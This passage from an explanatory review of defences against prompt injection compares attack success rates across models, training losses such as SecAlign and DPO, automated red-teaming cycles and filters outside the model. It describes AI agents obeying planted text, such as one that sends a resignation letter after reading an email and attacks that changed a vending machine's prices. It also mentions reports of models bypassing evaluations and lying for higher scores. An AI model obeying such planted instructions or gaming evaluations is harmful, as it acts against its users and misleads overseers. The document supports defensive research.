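None of these scores reveals which training method produced it, so they are not evidence for or against DPO.

### Outside tests of current models

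Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, provides a partial check. Its benchmark measures how often at least one of several attacks succeeds in a scenario. Developers publish some of the results in their own system cards. These include the Anthropic figures below, which this section takes from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Other results come from Gray Swan's public tracker, which the company says it funds and edits independently. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the tracker's results.

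| Model | Published by | Safeguards | ASR, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | – | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | – | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | on | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | – | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan | – | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan | – | 64.7% |
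| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan | – | 94.3% |

A dash means that the setting is unclear. Results from different publications are not directly comparable, even when Gray Swan supplied the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol has two different figures, so the attacks or the settings must have differed. Opus 5's 2.0% therefore doesn't establish that it is more secure than Gemini 4 Argon. The gap between these models and Nemotron is far too large for such differences to explain.

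The tracker is also the best available sign of what has happened to Gemini since 2025. DeepMind said it would keep improving its adversarial training after Gemini 2.5, and the two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates in the tracker. But the tracker uses different attacks from DeepMind's, and its scores cannot show how much of the progress came from training.

Opus 5's ASR also rose with the number of attempts, from 0.2% for one to 2.0% for 15. In an earlier Gray Swan test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Opus 4.5's ASR was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate for 100 would have been about 99%. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios are much harder to break than others, but the rate was still far from levelling off after ten attempts.

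### Find, retrain, release, repeat

Companies now repeat this training as new attacks appear. In OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published in December, the company sets out the cycle for the agent in its Atlas browser:

1. An automated attacker, itself trained by reinforcement learning, proposes an injection and runs it against a simulated copy of the agent. It reads the agent's reasoning and actions, then revises the injection.
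2. When it finds a new kind of attack that works, OpenAI trains an updated agent on it, giving priority to attacks that the current agent fails to resist.
3. OpenAI uses the same findings to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.
4. It releases the update, and the search continues against the new version. Attacks that outsiders use in practice can also enter the cycle.

One attack found this way used an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a letter of resignation instead. After finding a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent and released it to all Atlas users.

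The cycle works well against known attacks. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of direct attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against the later GPT-5.6 Sol.

It offers much less assurance against an attacker who keeps searching for new attacks. By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI set it against, up to and including GPT-5.5. Several of those models had already been trained against GPT-Red's predecessors. Each round of training had made the models more robust to the attackers of the time, but a stronger attacker then found new weaknesses. GPT-5.6 resisted GPT-Red because OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks, so its low ASR is weak evidence of how it would do against the next attacker.

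A model stays the same between releases while outsiders can keep testing it, so its developer needs to find new attacks quickly. OpenAI hopes to stay ahead because it can read its models' weights and hidden reasoning, knows its own defences and has more computing power than most attackers. Its own automated attacker did find strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, but this doesn't show that it finds every new attack before someone else does.

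Attackers do not always need long access to the live system. OpenAI let GPT-Red refine its attacks on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. On the real machine, the attacks changed prices and cancelled another customer's order.

Retraining also makes older tests less informative. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection evaluations because recent models pass nearly every case. A company that kept reporting such results would appear almost perfectly secure whether or not its models had improved against new attacks.

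### Do the companies expect to solve it?

The companies do not claim that training will end the problem. Shi and colleagues cite an academic consensus that this kind of vulnerability is "not fully solvable" through training alone. They call adversarial training necessary but want it combined with protections in the surrounding system. OpenAI compares prompt injection with online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its stated aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive. When Opus 4.5 was released, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* called the problem "far from" solved.

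All three statements date from 2025, before the large improvements of 2026. Anthropic may since have solved the problem for browsers, as The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 suggests. But in Gray Swan's broader test, Opus 5 still failed in about one scenario in 50 within 15 attempts, and a real attacker can make many more attempts.

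## What the cases share, and why defences built on training break

Most of the defences described so far did well on fixed tests, but most of those that faced an adaptive attacker did much worse against it. The table lists each model's training data and loss, and how one important test compared with the training.

| Defence | Training attacks | Loss | Test attacks | Could attackers adapt? | ASR |
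|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, five models | Simple injections | SFT | Optimised strings | Yes | 27–60% |
| SecAlign, five models | Simple injections | DPO | Optimised strings | Yes | 1–14% |
| Meta-SecAlign, Qwen3.6-27B | Simple injections | DPO | Prose from a search | Yes | 93.7% |
| The same with stronger attacks | Attacks from another search | DPO | Prose from a search | Yes | 60.9% |
| SecPO, Qwen3.6-27B | Attacks from another search | DPO with a clean-input reference | Prose from a search | Yes | 13.3% |
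| SecOPD, Qwen3.6-27B | Simple injections | A score for each token | Prose from a search | Yes | 86.7% |
| The same with stronger attacks | Attacks from another search | A score for each token | Prose from a search | Yes | 34.4% |
| BCT, Qwen3-8B | Simple injections | SFT | New forms, one-word goal | Yes | 94.4% |
| ACT, Qwen3-8B | Simple injections | Matching activations | New forms, one-word goal | Yes | 59.3% |
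| RETA, Qwen3-4B | Varied attacks on agents | Reinforcement learning | Prose from a search, similar tasks | Yes | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5, calendar | Attacks from three searches | SFT and reinforcement learning | One of those searches, run again | Yes | 94.6% |
| Puzzle defence, Qwen3-8B | Five kinds of puzzle | SFT, then DPO | Three of the same kinds | No | (57.8% accuracy) |
| OI-Bench defence, Qwen3-8B | 16 directives | DPO | The same 16 | No | 15.4% |
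| False-memory defence, Qwen-2.5-14B | False memories | Probably SFT | Similar memories, other tasks | No | 1.7% |

### The loss and the training attacks

Rates from different tests aren't comparable, but the five for Qwen3.6-27B all come from genetic search on the SEP benchmark. Training on stronger attacks lowered the ASR there by 33 percentage points with the DPO loss and by 52 with SecOPD's token scores. When the training attacks were simple, switching from the DPO loss to SecOPD's lowered the ASR only from 93.7% to 86.7%. When they were strong, switching from the DPO loss to SecPO's lowered it from 60.9% to 13.3%.

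The loss seems to matter more in two other comparisons. SecAlign did far better than StruQ after training on the same kind of attacks, and ACT beat BCT by 35 points on the same data. But the attackers in those tests were weaker, since one used generic optimisers and the other had eight attempts per case. A better loss probably makes a successful attack harder to find, but a stronger search can remove much of that advantage.

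On fixed tests, the choice of model makes little difference to how well the defence works. Chen and colleagues applied Meta-SecAlign to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.6-27B and Llama 4 Scout, and the attack success rate on SEP fell from above 96% to between 5% and 7% in all three models. The choice of attack matters much more. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested SecAlign's Llama-3-8B with various attacks on two benchmarks and found attack success values from 0.05 to 0.88 for the same weights.

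### Training without a search for the worst input

Wang and colleagues object that DPO minimises an average loss and doesn't address the worst case. This objection applies equally to SFT and activation matching.

A simple inequality shows how little a good average can guarantee. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in training and $q(x)$ its probability when an attacker chooses the inputs. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the model obeys the planted text in $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

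$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[f] \;\le\; \Big(\max_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big)\, \mathbb{E}_{p}[f].$$

If no input is more than ten times as common among the attacks as in training, a failure rate of 0.5% on training inputs can rise to at most 5% under attack. If the attacker writes text that training never produces, the ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no guarantee. The model may still resist such text, as SecAlign's models resisted many optimised strings, but that depends on how the model happens to generalise.

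Even a simple attack can fall outside the training data. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested the released Meta-SecAlign-70B on 2,002 paired AgentDojo episodes, including some with planted instructions that take effect only at a later turn. Immediate injections succeeded 18.7% of the time without the defence and never with it. Delayed injections still succeeded 11.8% of the time with the defence, always at the later turn. Meta-SecAlign's training covers only single turns, but by the later turn the instruction was part of the conversation's history and the newest message was a harmless one from the real user.

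The gains from stronger training attacks support this explanation, because those training runs added the missing search. But searching for attacks during training protects only against the attacks it finds. In the calendar scenario, Gemini 2.5 still failed against new attack text from one of the searches used to generate its training attacks.

### When the good answer loses probability

To predict which pairs cause likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen answer's probability that DPO can allow, Razin and colleagues devised a score. For each answer, they add up the hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which the model predicts each next token. With $H_w$ as the sum for the chosen answer and $H_l$ as the sum for the rejected one, the score is

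$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, so the chosen one should lose more probability. To check this, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. Ranking the sets by score gave the same order as ranking them by how much probability the chosen answers lost, and in the sets with low scores the chosen answers became more likely.

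The score also helps explain their experiment in which DPO made a model refuse fewer unsafe requests. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised the refusal rate instead, and by more than adding an SFT term to the loss did.

*DPO-Shift* links the problem to the usual way of collecting preferences, in which several models answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. SecAlign's pairs answer two unrelated tasks, which should help. But Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often have a rejected answer longer than the chosen one, because the embeddings of different answers usually point in broadly similar directions. SecAlign draws its second task at random, so many of its pairs must have a longer rejected answer, as does the pair that sets a colour code against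 a whole sentence. A developer could check the scores before training, since computing them takes a single pass of the model over the data.

Displacement would better explain why a model stops giving useful answers than why it obeys an attacker. *Heads of Security* (2026) may contain an example. In its rerun of SecAlign on InjecAgent, 90% to 95% of the outputs were invalid. In one setting, the model obeyed none of 100 injections, but 91 of its outputs were unusable. An unfamiliar output format could also have caused this, so it isn't direct evidence of displacement.

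Under adaptive attack, the defended model gives the answer the attacker wants, so the answer rejected in training has become likely again. StruQ and BCT also broke, though their losses contain no margin, so DPO's relative margin can't be the general reason trained defences fail. It can still make DPO weaker than it might be, which is SecPO's argument for changing the reference model.

### Suppression without removal

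Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO changes inside a model. They trained GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones. Its average toxicity on prompts chosen to provoke it fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then looked at the layers known as MLPs, each of which computes

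$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Here $x$ is the model's internal state at one token. Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the function $a$ is large when $x$ matches the key. The neuron then adds its value to the state, which makes certain words more likely, including insults and swear words for some values.

DPO left these values almost unchanged. Every set of weights in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted $x$ so that it matched the toxic keys less often. When Lee and colleagues made seven of those keys ten times as large, $x$ matched them again and toxicity returned to 0.458, while the model's fluency stayed the same.

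Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, corrected the part of this account about where the suppression happens. They studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with up to eight billion parameters. In each, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity and left everything else unchanged. This produced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Most of the effect came from slight shifts across all the neurons, nearly half of which pushed towards toxicity. In all four models the values barely moved, so there is still no sign that DPO erased what the model could do.

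These experiments concern toxicity, and Lee and colleagues restored it by editing weights, which someone who plants text in a web page can't do. There is less evidence from models defended against planted text. *RAISED* (2026) compared versions of Gemma-4-12B on AgentDojo inputs with and without planted text. The undefended model began the attacker's tool call in 45 of 72 cases. The version trained with SecAlign++, the recipe behind Meta-SecAlign, did so in 10. The version trained with RAISED, which teaches a model to behave as it would without the injection, did so in 9. Yet the planted text affected the early layers similarly in all three, so the defended models evidently still processed it. Gupta and colleagues' consistency-trained models likewise kept the components that carry a hint to the answer.

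Behaviour suppressed by other training methods can also return. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studies a method in which prompts request an unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning and the request is dropped afterwards. This can suppress the behaviour in normal use, but some later prompts bring it back. The study tests whether these are the prompts that put the model in an internal state close to the one it had during training.

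Removing a model's ability to follow planted instructions is not a sensible defence against prompt injection, because the model uses the same skills to obey its user and would be useless without them. Training can only teach it when to use those skills. That depends on the model recognising whose text it is reading, which role tags have been shown to influence only weakly. The fact that training only suppresses the behaviour therefore explains why an attacker has something to recover, but not how easily text alone can recover it.

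### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a suitable prompt can always bring back suppressed behaviour. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. They then treat the model $P$ as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text, $P_-$, and a well-behaved one, $P_+$:

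$$P = w\,P_- + (1-w)\,P_+ .$$

Alignment training makes the weight $w$ small. The theorem requires $w$ to be above zero and makes two further assumptions:

- $P_-$ behaves badly after every possible prompt. Its expected score never exceeds some negative number $\gamma$.
- The two sources remain distinguishable. On text drawn from $P_-$, the average KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence stays above a constant $d > 0$, however long the text already is.

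Then, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. The guaranteed length of that prompt, in sentences, is

$$n = \frac{1}{d}\Big(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\Big).$$

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which source is speaking. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the text comes from the bad source are

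$$\frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Each sentence typical of $P_-$ raises the logarithm of these odds by more than $d$ on average, so a few such sentences can outweigh a tiny $w$. With $w$ at one in a billion, $d = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about five sentences, and making $w$ a million times smaller adds fewer than three more.

Wolf and colleagues estimated that $d$ lies between 5 and 20 for the behaviours they tested. They could not extract the bad source from a real model, so they substituted a version fine-tuned to behave badly. Text from that substitute turned Llama 2 13B Chat towards the bad behaviour after roughly three sentences, and a protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They also found signs that alignment training lowers $w$ but raises $d$, which would make the bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger, though they leave this as a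 conjecture.

The ideal DPO model fits the idea of suppression well. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a positive factor, so an answer that was possible before training never becomes impossible. But the theorem requires a source that behaves badly after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest, not just a bad answer with some probability left. A model that occasionally makes a mistake and then recovers may have no such source. The paper's abstract refers to any behaviour with a finite probability, which is easy to read as a broader claim than the theorem supports.

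Prompt injection also fits the framework poorly. The framework scores a sentence regardless of who asked for it, but a remark about dinosaurs is correct if the user requested it and wrong if the request came from a web page. The main theorem assumes that the attacker writes the whole prompt, whereas in prompt injection the input also contains a trusted instruction and markers that the attacker can't remove. A second theorem, which needs stronger assumptions, allows for protective text at the start of the prompt, and the attack must then grow in proportion to the length of that text. This theorem doesn't cover a reminder placed after the attack.

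The theorem also doesn't show how much work it takes to find a successful prompt, or how often an attacker with 800 attempts would succeed. It is compatible with SecPO's large improvement on Meta-SecAlign. It gives a reason to doubt claims of perfect security through training, but it can't be used to rank one loss above another or to predict an attack success rate.

### Does later fine-tuning wear a defence away?

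Many companies fine-tune released models again, and this can damage ordinary safety training. Lee and colleagues cite research in which as few as 100 examples undid a model's alignment. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes ways to limit the damage. The simplest is to mix safety examples into the new training data, but this usually takes many examples. BackdoorAlign adds a secret prefix of 150 random tokens to the safety examples, so that the model associates the prefix with safe answers. Eleven such examples can restore safety almost to its original level.

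That work is about harmful requests from a model's own user. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for prompt injection, which would mean fine-tuning a model such as Meta-SecAlign on unrelated tasks and then attacking it again.

The closest evidence on whether later training weakens a defence is indirect. After further training by Hermon and colleagues, Meta-SecAlign still obeyed almost none of their fixed probes, but that training also penalised obedience, so it reinforced the defence. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) added SecAlign++ to a Llama model already fine-tuned with DPO, and still measured a misalignment rate of 46% to 47%. This result shows that a recipe with a low ASR on standard tests may leave many failures in a new application. It isn't evidence that later training weakens a defence, because the study trained the defence last and used a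 different measure from ASR.

Fine-tuning for another purpose would probably weaken SecAlign's defence somewhat, because the defence consists of small changes to the model that the new training isn't designed to preserve. A developer could train the defence last or mix its preference pairs into the new data. Either way, the developer would have to repeat the adaptive tests, because the earlier results would no longer apply to the model in use.

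### Checks outside the model

Software around the model can enforce rules that don't depend on the model's judgement. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested both this kind of protection and protection that relies on the model. They placed three secrets, including an access token, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and turned off its safety filters. An attacking agent running on the same model sent ten messages per round and revised them based on the replies. Unlike most attackers in the earlier studies, it messaged the model directly as a user.

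| Defence | Round of the first near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Input screening | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Marking off the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking system text above user text | 247 |
| Security rules before and after | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All of these combined | None in 500 |

The output filter blocks any reply that contains part of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues tested the filter alone and the full combination in three runs each, with 5,000 attacks per run, and recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of that size would make 30,000.

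The task suits a filter unusually well because the secrets are a short list of known strings and no user ever has a legitimate reason to see them. The program only has to compare text, without working out what the user wanted or why the model wrote its reply. Nothing in the attacker's message can change how the program makes that comparison.

The zero may undercount leaks, because the scoring program, like the filter, searched for strings from the prompt. A secret that the model paraphrased or encoded could get past both. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

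They also didn't test any defence based on fine-tuning. Their finding that every defence relying on the model broke covers only four kinds of prompt instruction, each tested alone. When they removed the output filter from the full combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was too low for any reply to have contained a complete secret. That combination still included input screening, so this test didn't isolate the model either. It does show that several imperfect layers can work much better together than any one alone.

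Harmful output is much harder to filter when the harm depends on context. An assistant should send a passport number to the travel agent its user chose but not to an attacker. A false diagnosis or a summary with one altered sentence contains no forbidden string. To catch these cases, a filter would need the right answer or a way to determine what the user wanted, which is the problem the model itself failed to solve.

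Limited permissions address a different part of the problem. If the software gives an email summariser no command for sending messages, planted text can't make it send one, even if the text manipulates the model. Withholding the command has no downside when the task never needs it. But a travel assistant needs to make payments, and permission to pay, by itself, covers a hotel an attacker suggested as well as the one the user chose. Limits on the amount or the recipient reduce this risk, but they also block some legitimate bookings. Restrictions on tools also can't stop planted text from changing the wording of a summary.

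A check can run outside the model and still be unreliable. Input screening ran outside it, using fixed patterns and a second language model, and failed before any of the defences in the prompt. It had to recognise every possible way of asking for the secrets, whereas the output filter had to recognise only the secrets. The filter PIGuard also did much worse under adaptive attack in the tests of RETA, and Anthropic's production safeguards didn't stop every attack on Claude Opus 4.6.

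Combining layers helps most when they fail on different attacks. If a trained model and a filter each let through 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, only 1% get past both. An adaptive attacker searches for text that defeats both, which makes the failures less independent, so a developer has to test the whole system instead of multiplying the separate rates.
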